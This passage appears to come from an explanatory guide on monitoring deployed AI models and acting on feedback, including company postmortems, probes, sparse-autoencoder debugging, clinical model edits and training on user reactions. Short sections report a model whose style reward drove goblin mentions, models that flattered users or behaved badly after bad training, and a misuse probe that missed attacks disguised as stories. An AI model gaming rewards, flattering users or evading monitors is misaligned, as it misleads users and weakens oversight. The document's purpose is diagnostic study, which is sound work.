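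When faults are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the physicians checked 200 sound letters, the standard error of the specificity is about two percentage points. A specificity of 88% would give a corrected rate of 2.6%, and 92% would give 7.3%. The physicians should therefore spend most of their time on sound letters. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest. In one of their examples, about 200 labelled answers gave a confidence interval ten points wide, which would be too wide to be useful for a failure rate of 5%.

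The grader's error rates can also change when the model it grades changes. Suppose a new version writes longer letters, and only 3% are faulty, but the grader wrongly flags more good letters when they are long, so its specificity falls to 85%. It now flags 17% of letters. Correcting that figure with the old specificity gives an estimated fault rate of 9%, which makes the new version look worse than the old one even though it is better.

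In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found such a reversal in real data. Two graders marked answers by two small models to university-level questions. For each grader, Fiedler calculated sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Applying the grader's error rates on one model's answers to both models could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The hospital should recheck its grader with fresh human labels whenever it changes the model that writes the letters.

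### Anthropic's three overlapping faults in 2025

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's model, Claude, was giving worse answers. Willison points out in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often prove unfounded. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints about Claude from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September, attributes the problems to three faults in the infrastructure that runs the model.

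| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model start going to the wrong servers (0.8% of its requests) |
| 25 August | Misconfigured servers start to produce stray characters |
| 25 or 26 August | New code for choosing tokens exposes a compiler bug (the postmortem gives both dates) |
| 29 August | A routine change in load balancing sends more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints jump |
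| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| 2 September | Anthropic reverses the misconfiguration |
| 4 September | Anthropic corrects the routing and withdraws the new token code from the Haiku 3.5 model |
| 12 September | Anthropic withdraws the token code from Opus 3, after further reports from users |
| 16 September | The routing fix reaches all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google Cloud, but not yet all of Amazon's |

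The wrong servers were ones that Anthropic had set up for long inputs of up to a million tokens. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, its coding assistant, had at least one message go to these servers. Some of those users were affected much more than others, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too. On Amazon's platform, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's they stayed below 0.0004%.

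The misconfigured servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the answer, or a programmer might get code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The compiler bug was the hardest to find. Since December 2024, Anthropic had used a workaround for a fault that occasionally discarded the most probable token. In August its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug that made a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations had run before it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched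 to an exact but slightly less efficient method. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the new code there as well.

Anthropic gives several reasons why the diagnosis was slow. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still pass a test that checks only the final answer. The results were also noisy. Privacy rules prevented engineers from reading most of the conversations in which users had encountered the faults. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't suggest a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them to that day's load-balancing change.

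An average over all traffic can hide a fault like the routing error. Suppose that 5% of answers normally fail, but half of the answers from the wrong servers fail. If those servers handle 0.8% of requests, the overall failure rate rises to only 5.4%. The company would need to grade about 15,000 answers for that increase to exceed two standard deviations. If it graded answers from each type of server separately, 20 answers from the wrong servers would be enough, because about ten would fail instead of one.

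Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and would run quality checks continuously on its live systems. It added a test for unexpected characters before each release and promised tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the case as resolved on 17 September.

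### Two postmortems from 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published another postmortem with a similar story. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), the faults were in the product around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program look frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April, after users said they preferred better answers.
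- On 26 March, it began to delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to the prompt that limited text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Again, neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's own use of the model reproduced the complaints at first. Two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug from the company's engineers, who needed more than a week to confirm the cause. They found the damage from the new instruction through ablation, removing one line of the prompt at a time and rerunning a broader set of tests than they had used before the release. One of these tests showed a drop of 3%. The hospital could test the prompt for its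 discharge letters in the same way.

Anthropic now tests every change to the prompt on each model and is having more of its staff use the same version as customers. Some users were unconvinced, including one quoted by Fortune (2026) who appreciated the postmortem but did not trust that the company had found every fault.

In the other case, the fault was in the model itself. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. After users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, a safety researcher asked colleagues to check for the two words when they examined the model's verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, but the increase did not seem alarming.

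When ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins grew with GPT-5.4, OpenAI compared groups of users. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The team then compared training outputs with and without creature words for the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs with those words. Mentions had also increased in training samples without the Nerdy prompt, so the habit had spread beyond the setting that rewarded it.

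Such incidents remain common. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI announced on its status page that it was investigating another model, but did not initially give a cause (*6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*, 2026).

### Probes for problems that are already known

None of the reports on the four company investigations mentions using a tool that looks inside the model by reading its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network calculates for every token. One such tool is a probe, a small classifier that a developer trains on the activations from labelled examples to estimate, for instance, whether a request is malicious.

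Google uses probes in production to detect attempts to misuse its Gemini models for cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that read and classified each request. The chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for the language model, but it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run because it uses activations that Gemini calculates anyway. When the probe decided the clear cases and the language model decided the uncertain 8%, the error was lower than with either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

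The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so it is a poor measure of how many attacks a probe misses. The chosen probe missed 42% of the attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes can also fail when the inputs change. A simple probe that averaged over all the tokens missed 99% of attacks inside very long inputs, while the chosen design missed 3%.

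The hospital could use a probe only if it ran an open model on its own servers or if its supplier ran the probe, because a supplier normally returns only text. Until recently it would also have had to write much of the software, since research tools for reading activations don't work with the programs that serve many users at once. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents free software that connects the two. In a test with GPT-2, a small old model, on a laptop, eight probes added 1.28 milliseconds, or about 2.7%, to the time per token. The paper has no timings for the graphics chips that most companies use, and the software's connection to vLLM, a widely used serving program, is still experimental.

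A probe can estimate how many other conversations have the problem described in a complaint, but only after people have labelled enough examples of it. It can't identify a problem that nobody has described. The hospital has only 10,000 letters a month, so it can afford a grader, which can also compare each letter with the drug list. The lower cost of probes matters far more to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

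The variation that makes complaints hard to reproduce has little effect on a probe if the text it reads stays the same. In Khatri's tests on sentiment and spam, changing the batch size or number format reversed only 0.076% of verdicts when the probe read the same prompt. When the model had generated different text, 12.9% changed. An investigator should therefore run the probe on the saved text of the bad answer, not on a newly generated answer.

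### Tracing a bad answer to features inside the model

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Many features correspond to a recognisable topic or tone, so a developer can investigate which ones contributed to a bad answer.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, did this at OpenAI, where the autoencoders typically have two million features. The exact method would be to set one feature to its average level, calculate how much less likely the bad answer becomes, and repeat this for every feature. That would take two million runs, so they use an approximation:

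effect of a feature ≈ −(slope of the loss) × (feature's level − its average level)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, and the slope is how fast the loss changes as the feature gets stronger. One backward pass through the model gives the slopes for all the features. If a feature's slope is −0.2 and its level is 3 above average, its estimated effect is 0.6. Lowering the feature to its average level would therefore make the answer about 0.55 times as likely, since e^−0.6 ≈ 0.55. The estimate is poor if the slope changes much between the current level and the average.

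They calculated these effects for pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompt and kept the 100 features with the largest average difference. To test whether a feature caused the behaviour, they strengthened or suppressed it, generated new answers, and had a language model grade them.

Researchers tried this method on two models. The first had learned from inaccurate health information and then behaved badly on other subjects too. The second sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, which resembles the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025. The researchers used 35 pairs of answers from the first model and 148 from the second. The same feature ranked first in both cases. It was associated with provocative, extreme language, and strengthening it in a well-behaved model increased bad behaviour by 53% in one test and unwarranted agreement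 by 40% in the other.

These were laboratory demonstrations, and OpenAI had created the first problem on purpose. The method requires the model's weights, a trained autoencoder and a prompt that produces both good and bad answers. It could help a developer decide what kind of training data to examine after a complaint about tone. It would have helped little with Anthropic's compiler bug, which caused errors after the model had calculated the probabilities.

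### Comparing two versions from the inside

If complaints began after an update, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same text and list the features whose levels changed most. This requires both sets of weights, and the developer still has to generate and grade many answers to find out which changes matter. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that training GPT-4o on bad advice weakened some features related to helpful assistants, and that these features affected how well the model behaved.

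The features that change most during training are not necessarily the ones that cause the behaviour people complain about. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the 100 features that had changed most with the 100 that their attribution method had chosen. Fewer of the most-changed features could alter the bad behaviour, and their average effect was smaller. The researchers expect choosing features by size of change to work even less well after broader training, which most commercial updates involve, because it changes many features for unrelated reasons.

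Autoencoders can also help without a second version of the model, by sorting large amounts of text. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a search of the training data for Tulu 3, an open model. The search showed that math questions in a particular format had taught the model to add "I hope it is correct" to its answers. OpenAI didn't use an autoencoder to trace the goblins in its models' responses to a training reward. It counted words and compared groups of responses, which was possible because it already knew which words to count.

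*Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a Stanford website, cites evidence that sparse autoencoders do worse than simple methods on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and controlling concepts in language models. It also repeats the wider criticism that elaborate tools are often no better than plain data analysis. OpenAI finds it useful to read the reasoning that some models write before they answer, but warns that this may not always be the case. A developer can check whether an autoencoder is worth using by asking a person or another language model what distinguishes the same pairs of good and bad answers. If their description is as good as the autoencoder's, the developer can test it by changing the prompt or the training data, without examining the model's internals.

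## Turning an observation into a change

A nurse at the invented hospital notices that when patients' already fast breathing speeds up, their scores sometimes go down. One patient's score fell from 0.30 to 0.24 as the respiratory rate rose from 28 to 34 breaths a minute. The data scientist reruns the case, changes only the respiratory rate, and sees the same drop. The inputs are correct and the software works, so the fault is in what the model has learned.

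The nurse has described what is wrong but not what to change. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, offer a taxonomy of the options. Feedback concerns either single observations, such as this patient's score, or the whole domain, such as "faster breathing never makes a patient safer". An update alters one of three parts of the training objective:

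θ̂ = the θ in Θ that minimises the sum of L(x, y; θ) over every (x, y) in D

Here D is the dataset of past patients, with inputs x and outcomes y. The parameters θ are the numbers that training adjusts, and Θ is the set of values they may take. The loss function L measures the error on each patient. A dataset update replaces D, a loss function update replaces L, and a parameter space update replaces Θ. Two kinds of feedback and three kinds of update make six combinations.

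| Feedback | Dataset | Loss function | Parameter space |
|---|---|---|---|
| On single observations | A physician corrects the labels of 40 cases | Missing a patient in septic shock counts as ten errors | The model gets a new input that separates the misjudged cases from the rest |
| On the whole domain | The developer adds artificial records in which an irrelevant input is unrelated to the outcome | The model pays a penalty for using an irrelevant input | A physician redraws the curve that links age to risk |

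Chen and colleagues drew the methods from published research, much of which doesn't involve a domain expert. They don't rank the methods or say how to choose an update for a given piece of feedback.

### One remark, three updates

To update the dataset, the data scientist first asks why the model learned this pattern. Patients who breathe very fast usually get oxygen and a doctor within minutes, so many never reach intensive care, and the training data list them as having stayed well. A physician could review those records and relabel the patients who would probably have deteriorated without treatment. Retraining the model on the corrected labels should make the fault less frequent, but may not eliminate it.

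To update the loss function, the data scientist adds a penalty for each patient whose score would fall if the respiratory rate rose:

L′ = L + λ × (drop in score)²

For the nurse's patient, the drop is 0.06 and the penalty is 0.0036λ. A patient whose score would stay the same or rise adds no penalty. Some drops will remain if λ is small, while a very large λ almost rules them out.

To update the parameter space, the data scientist can replace the respiratory rate with two inputs, how far it is above 20 breaths a minute and how far it is below 12. The data scientist then considers only models whose risk score never falls as either input increases. XGBoost, a widely used program that builds a model from many small decision trees, has a setting for such monotonic constraints. Requiring that the score never fall as the respiratory rate rises would be wrong across the whole range, because the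 nurse was talking about patients who already breathe fast, and six breaths a minute is more dangerous than 14.

### Correcting and adding cases

Corrections to labels have to cover errors in both directions. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 past patients deteriorated, but the records miss 20 of them and wrongly list 20 others. The recorded rate is still correct, at 10%. If the hospital corrects only the 20 missed patients, because those are the ones nurses complained about, the recorded rate rises to 12% and the retrained model's scores will be too high on average.

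When a model does badly on a small group, the developer can collect more cases from that group or give the existing ones more weight. Dialysis patients make up 200 of the hospital's 10,000 monthly admissions, or 2%. Counting each of them five times raises their share to 1,000 of 10,800, or 9%. But reweighting adds no information. If only 12 dialysis patients in the training data deteriorated, the model now depends five times as heavily on those 12. Most of the errors that the hospital found among dialysis patients also involved a missing blood test, so the developer should repair that data feed first.

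Relabelling 1,000 cases would also take a physician about 167 hours. The nurse stated a general rule in a few seconds, which is a much better use of time if the rule is true.

### Rules about the direction of risk

*Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (Abbas, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of problem as the nurse's. The researchers used data from a British trial to train an XGBoost model to predict whether bladder cancer would return in 435 patients, 153 of whom had a recurrence. They then made one measurement worse for each patient, kept the others the same, and checked whether the predicted risk fell. It fell in 74.3% of the tests that raised the tumour's stage and in 90.2% of those that added carcinoma in situ, a sign of more serious disease.

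The data contained the same pattern. The cancer returned in 45.1% of patients at the lowest stage and 28.4% at the next, probably because doctors treated the more serious cases more aggressively, although the researchers couldn't test this directly. But the model had also learned some reversals that the data didn't support. Patients with more tumours had more recurrences in the trial, yet adding tumours lowered the predicted risk in 19.7% of tests.

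Abbas and colleagues retrained the model with a constraint that risk must never fall as any of seven measurements worsens. This necessarily removed the reversals, without reducing accuracy (the AUROC was 0.718 before and 0.723 after). Because the AUROC hardly changed, it could not have revealed the fault. The direction of the attributions did reveal it, though calibration and a ranking of inputs by average attribution did not. A hospital that already calculates attributions can therefore check whether each input pushes the score the right way.

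A score that stays flat as stage rises also satisfies the constraint, and the new model did not learn that a higher stage is worse. It practically ignored stage, which fell to 17th of 18 inputs in importance. The researchers consider this safer than a reversed effect, because another hospital may treat its patients differently. At the invented hospital, a constrained model might give 0.30 at both 28 and 34 breaths, an improvement that would only partly satisfy the nurse. The researchers also had no outside patients to test on, and they calculated that a model with 18 inputs needed 1,454 patients.

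A much larger study also found that constraints reduced accuracy little, if at all. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, predicted ten-year survival using records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. The AUROC was 0.77 with or without constraints on nine inputs. Constraints improved performance only when the training set had 100 or 200 patients, and constraints that contradicted clinical knowledge worsened performance. If accuracy drops after a team adds an expert's rule, the rule may therefore be wrong or too broad.

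Experts sometimes reject a pattern that is in the data. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* describes a 2023 intensive care model. Without a constraint, the model rated patients with a coma score of 3, the deepest coma, as safer than those with a score of 6.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

Other complaints concern an input that shouldn't matter, such as the time of a blood test on a ward that takes routine samples at 4 a.m. The simplest remedy is to delete the input. That is harder with pictures, where the irrelevant thing may be a coloured patch beside a mole. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) proposes a penalty instead. Apart from a standard term that keeps the parameters small, the loss is

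loss = error of the answers + λ × sum of (A × slope)²

A is 1 for every input that an expert has marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest. An input's slope is how much the logarithms of the predicted probabilities change when that input changes slightly. The model can still use a marked input, but is penalized for it. Rewarding relevant inputs would be harder, because nobody knows in advance how large their slopes should be.

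*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) tested this method and five others on pictures of handwritten digits and clothes. A square in the corner indicated the right answer in the training pictures but not in the test pictures. An ordinary model classified 78.9% of the test digits and 58.3% of the clothes correctly. Penalizing the model for using the corner raised these figures to 98.8% and 89.4%, about as high as for a model trained without the squares, and a few dozen marked pictures were enough to do this.

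None of the six methods improved on the ordinary model's 88.4% on real photographs of skin lesions. The penalty did make the model rely less on coloured patches, but its attributions then showed that it was also using the photographs' dark corners.

One method raised accuracy on pictures of digits by 18.2 points when the researchers marked the right parts of the pictures, and by 17.8 points when they marked arbitrary parts. An improvement after an expert's correction therefore doesn't prove that the expert was right. A team can check by retraining with random marks and comparing the results.

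Penalties can also remove or weaken useful inputs. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) analyses linear models in which nobody has marked which inputs are misleading. If a misleading input and a genuine cause always rise and fall together, a penalty that favours few inputs may keep the misleading one and discard the cause. A penalty that shrinks all the unmarked inputs weakens the genuine causes too. A nurse who can tell the two apart is therefore valuable.

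### Editing a model by hand

Clinicians can change some models directly, without retraining. A generalised additive model adds up a separate contribution from each input:

log odds of deterioration = β₀ + f₁(respiratory rate) + f₂(age) + …

Each f is a curve that a physician can look at and redraw without affecting the others. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for this called GAM Changer. Suppose the curve for respiratory rate has the values 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 in four successive ranges, each with the same number of patients. The tool can remove the dip with the smallest possible change, replacing the two middle values with their average to give 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6.

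Two physicians on the research team used the tool, one of them to edit a model that predicts death from pneumonia. The model had learned from 14,199 patients that asthma lowers the risk, probably because patients with asthma had received care sooner. The team set the effect of asthma to zero. The model also predicted about the same risk for people over 100 as for people 30 years younger, so the team raised the predicted risk for those over 100 to that of slightly younger patients.

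The tool calculated the effect of the age edit on 5,000 patients. The edit affected 28 of them, disproportionately women, and the model now wrongly predicted death for two. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.04 percentage points, but those two were 7% of the patients affected. A team should therefore measure an edit's effect on the patients it affects as well as on all patients.

In a sepsis model for children, the risk curve was flat for moderately fast breathing. The physician chose not to replace the flat part with a tidier, straight rising line because asthma and bronchiolitis often make children breathe at those rates without sepsis.

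Wang and colleagues show that physicians can make such edits, but not that patients benefit from them. The 5,000 patients came from the training data, and the paper has no results from the team's planned hospital study. The method also requires an additive model, since a neural network has no separate curves to redraw.

### Learning from corrected letters

Physicians who correct a hospital's drafted discharge letters give feedback without any extra work, and the hospital can use the corrected letters to train the language model. But some corrections may add information the model had no access to. For example, a physician may add that a patient's daughter will collect the tablets, having heard this at the bedside. If the hospital trains the model on many letters like this, the model may learn to make up similar details.

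Additions of this kind are common. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,000 consultations from a commercial product that drafts clinical notes. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one edit that the model's input didn't support.

No public collection of such edits exists, so the researchers simulated some. Three small open models summarised 5,821 hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 revised the drafts to match what clinicians had written at the time. Training on all the revisions made the models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the patients' records. One model's score for factual accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.39 to 1.94.

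Jeong and colleagues then undid the unsupported edits before training. The models still improved and stayed about as faithful to the records as before. Nurse practitioners compared summaries of ten stays. In eight of the ten, they found the original model's summary better supported than that of the model trained on all the edits. The model trained on the filtered edits was at least as good as the original in nine.

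The filter was another language model, and it made mistakes. On drafts from one of the three models, it agreed with clinicians 78% of the time about whether the records supported an edit. It agreed with them in only 13 of 25 cases about whether an edit was a general improvement or a matter of personal style. Real physicians may also edit differently from GPT-5.5. All six researchers had ties to Abridge, a company that sells AI for clinical notes.

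The hospital can sort its physicians' edits in the same way. If the physicians keep adding facts that the model never received, the hospital should give the model those facts. If they keep correcting statements that contradict the record, their corrections are good training data. A hospital that can't retrain the model can turn the corrections into prompt instructions, adding one at a time and generating new letters from the same notes to see what each instruction does.

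*PersonaEdit* (2026) edited a language model to fit individual users. For the ten users whose answers the model had matched worst, its accuracy rose from 28% to 40%. The answers reflected personal preferences rather than expert corrections.

### Changing the surroundings of the model

Many problems have a better remedy outside the model. Barker, Kallina and colleagues (2023), in *FeedbackLogs*, call such remedies ecosystem updates.

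| Change | Example at the hospital | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The screen shows the respiratory rate the model received, and when | Staff can't see that an input is wrong or old |
| Instructions | Training explains that the score covers the next day, not the next hour | Staff and model are answering different questions |
| Threshold | The hospital flags 1,200 patients instead of 1,000 | The ranking is good, but the list is too short |
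| Permitted uses | Ward teams may not rely on low scores for dialysis patients | The model fails for one identifiable group |
| Withdrawal | The hospital switches the model off | The harm is serious and the hospital can't contain it |

The hospital can estimate how a new threshold would change the ward teams' workload. If 10% of the patients ranked 1,001 to 1,200 would deteriorate, flagging them too would find 20 more deteriorating patients a month. Ward teams would make 200 more checks, or ten for each additional patient found.

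Barker and colleagues describe, as one example, a national healthcare provider's software that offers chlamydia treatment based on an online questionnaire. Patients and psychologists warned that vulnerable people might misunderstand a question or not know the answer. The team added an "I don't know" option, which leads to a help screen and sometimes to a phone call with an expert. No change to the model could have recovered the right answer from a patient's guess. The team expected fewer wrong decisions but had not yet measured the effect.

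Withdrawal can be temporary, and it is the right choice if leaving the model in use would endanger patients while the developer repairs it. An expert may also object to using any model for a particular decision. Chen and colleagues take this objection seriously but leave it out of their taxonomy, so a team that works through the six combinations will not encounter it. The team should ask about it before choosing an update.

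Sometimes the hospital should change nothing. The outcomes may not support a nurse's belief about patients with dementia. Or precision may have fallen only because ward teams are treating flagged patients successfully, in which case retraining on the new outcomes would do harm. Leaving a rare, minor error in place may also be less risky than deploying a new version.

### When experts disagree

Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to edit a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than those with a little debt. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since people without debts may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway. One argued that other inputs already covered experience with credit, and the other did not want to punish people for having no debt.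 A third wanted to consult finance experts first, and a fourth kept the pattern.

These people disagreed partly about facts and partly about what is fair, and a team should separate the two. If a physician doubts that risk keeps rising with the respiratory rate, the data scientist can compare past patients at 28 and 34 breaths per minute, allowing for the treatment they received.

Data can't settle a disagreement about priorities. Suppose a physician would accept 20 extra checks to find one more deteriorating patient, while the head nurse on a short-staffed ward would accept eight. Flagging 1,200 patients takes ten checks per patient found, so the physician would support it and the nurse would oppose it, and neither would be mistaken. Someone with authority over staffing has to decide and give reasons.

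Chen and colleagues do not resolve how to combine conflicting feedback, and they warn that any method may favour some experts over others. For example, five physicians could outvote a dialysis nurse who is the only one of the six to see dialysis patients every day.

Vallon and colleagues asked five clinicians how each input affects survival, kept the inputs for which a majority agreed on a direction, and discussed these with a senior clinician. Where there was no majority, the model remained free to learn from the data. That is a sensible default, but a three-to-two vote would be weak support for a constraint that later data can't override.

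The researchers also asked six clinicians to choose between a constrained and an unconstrained model by comparing their explanations for 216 patients. The clinicians didn't know how the models differed. The more the explanations differed, the more likely the clinicians were to choose the constrained model. Only one clinician reviewed the explanations for each patient, so the experiment couldn't measure how often clinicians disagree.

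### Recording what happened to the feedback

A year later, somebody may ask why the model has a constraint on respiratory rate. Barker and colleagues designed the FeedbackLog to answer such questions. It has three parts:

- The starting point describes the data, the model and the measures of performance before anyone asks for feedback.
- Each record covers one round of feedback. Under elicitation, it names who gave the feedback, why the team asked them and what the team showed them. It then sets out the feedback itself. Under incorporation, it lists every update the team considered, where and when in the process each one belongs, the reason for it and its measured effect.
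- The final summary describes the data, the model and its performance after all the updates.

If the team decides to change nothing, the record should explain why. The hospital's record of the nurse's remark would list the relabelled data, the penalty and the constraint, and give the share of patients whose scores still fell after each.

Barker and colleagues demonstrate the log with a model that recognises vehicles in photographs. The assessor and the compliance team are hypothetical, but the measurements are real. The assessor requires more than 50% accuracy on a set of unusually difficult photographs, a measure labelled "robustness" in the log. The model's initial accuracy on this set is 34%.

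| Update | Part of the objective | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 34% |
| ResNet-101, a larger network | Parameter space | 39% |
| MEAL V2, which softens the labels | Loss function | 47% |
| CutMix, which combines parts of different training pictures | Dataset | 48% |
| ResNet-101 and CutMix together | Parameter space and dataset | 55% |

The improvement was large enough only when two updates were combined. Testing them separately showed that the larger network added 5 points and CutMix added 14. Together they added 21, slightly more than the sum.

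The log also shows gaps in the work. It has no result for MEAL V2 combined with CutMix, the two best single updates, so a reader can't tell whether the team chose the best pair. The compliance team had complained that the model was too confident in its predictions, but the final summary reports only robustness and doesn't address that complaint.

There is little evidence that FeedbackLogs work in practice. Barker and colleagues collected three logs from real projects and interviewed three practitioners, whom they found through their own contacts. The practitioners had no long-term experience of keeping a log, so their answers were expectations about the template. They expected the logs to help with audits and to keep technical and product teams informed about each other's work, but two thought chasing colleagues for their entries might be a nuisance.

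As with the log of predictions, leaving out names may not protect people. If only one dialysis nurse works nights, everyone will know who complained about the night-time scores, so the hospital should ask for that nurse's consent before recording the complaint.

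## Learning from the users of chatbots and coding assistants

A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users can't log each remark and the change it led to, as the hospital can with its nurses, so it converts users' reactions into numbers and trains the model on those. Most of these users are trying to finish a task, not to improve the model, so their reactions are hard to interpret.

### What users leave behind

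Jin, Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, for *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025). About 27% were opening requests and 40% were new requests. Another 27% repeated a request with some feedback, such as a correction or clearer wording, and 5% repeated it unchanged. Only 1% expressed satisfaction. Ratings are even rarer, with users of Meta's chatbot putting a heart on about one message in 1,000, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) by Han, Chen and colleagues.

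| Signal | How a developer can use it | What it doesn't measure |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb or heart | Train a second model to predict which answers people will like | Whether the answer was true, or helped in the long run |
| Rephrased request | Treat the first answer as worse than a new one | Whether the answer was bad or the request unclear |
| Correction | Rewrite the answer to match the correction | Whether the user was right |
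| Accepted or deleted code | Reward suggestions that people accept or keep | Whether the code is correct and secure |
| Abandoned chat | Count staying or returning as a good sign | Whether the person left satisfied or gave up |

Most of these uses involve reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People react only to the answers they see, so the developer often trains a reward model to predict how they would react to other answers.

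A correction contains more information than a thumb. The developer can ask the model to rewrite its answer in light of the correction, then train it to prefer the new version. One common method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

loss = −ln σ(β × (a − b))

Here a is how much training has raised the log probability of the rewritten answer, b is the same for the original, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β scales the difference between a and b. Before training, a and b are both 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, raising a to 2 and lowering b to −3 reduces the loss to 0.47.

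*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a training method that doesn't need a rewritten answer. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, gets an explanation, and complains. The method calculates how likely the model would have been to write each word of its answer if it had already seen the complaint. The words of the explanation are less likely than they were without it, so training discourages them.

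Many messages are too vague for either method. *WildReward* (2026) grades follow-up messages from 1 to 5 for satisfaction. If a message is neutral, such as "Okay, next question", the grader may judge the answer itself and choose 4 for a good one or 1 for a poor one, so the label reflects the grader's opinion instead of the user's.

Even clear feedback can be misleading. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praise a model for complying with a request it should have refused. They also labelled every user message in 34 WildChat conversations by hand, and found that 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Satisfied users have probably left by then, so long conversations overrepresent failures.

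### Reading conversations in aggregate

A company can also study conversations without training on them, to find out what people use the model for and where it goes wrong. Staff can't read millions of messages a day, and privacy rules limit what they may read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic has a language model do the reading:

1. The model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
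2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers. K-means clustering then assigns each summary to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
3. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum.
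4. The model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. A model checks the descriptions for private information, and Clio removes any group that fails.
6. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy and a map, which analysts can explore by language, length or other features.

To test Clio, its developers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in several languages. Clio identified the right broad category for 94% of them, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the groups shown to analysts contained private information. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

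Clio can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines. It also helped the company find harmless conversations that its safety filters had flagged and harmful ones they had missed.

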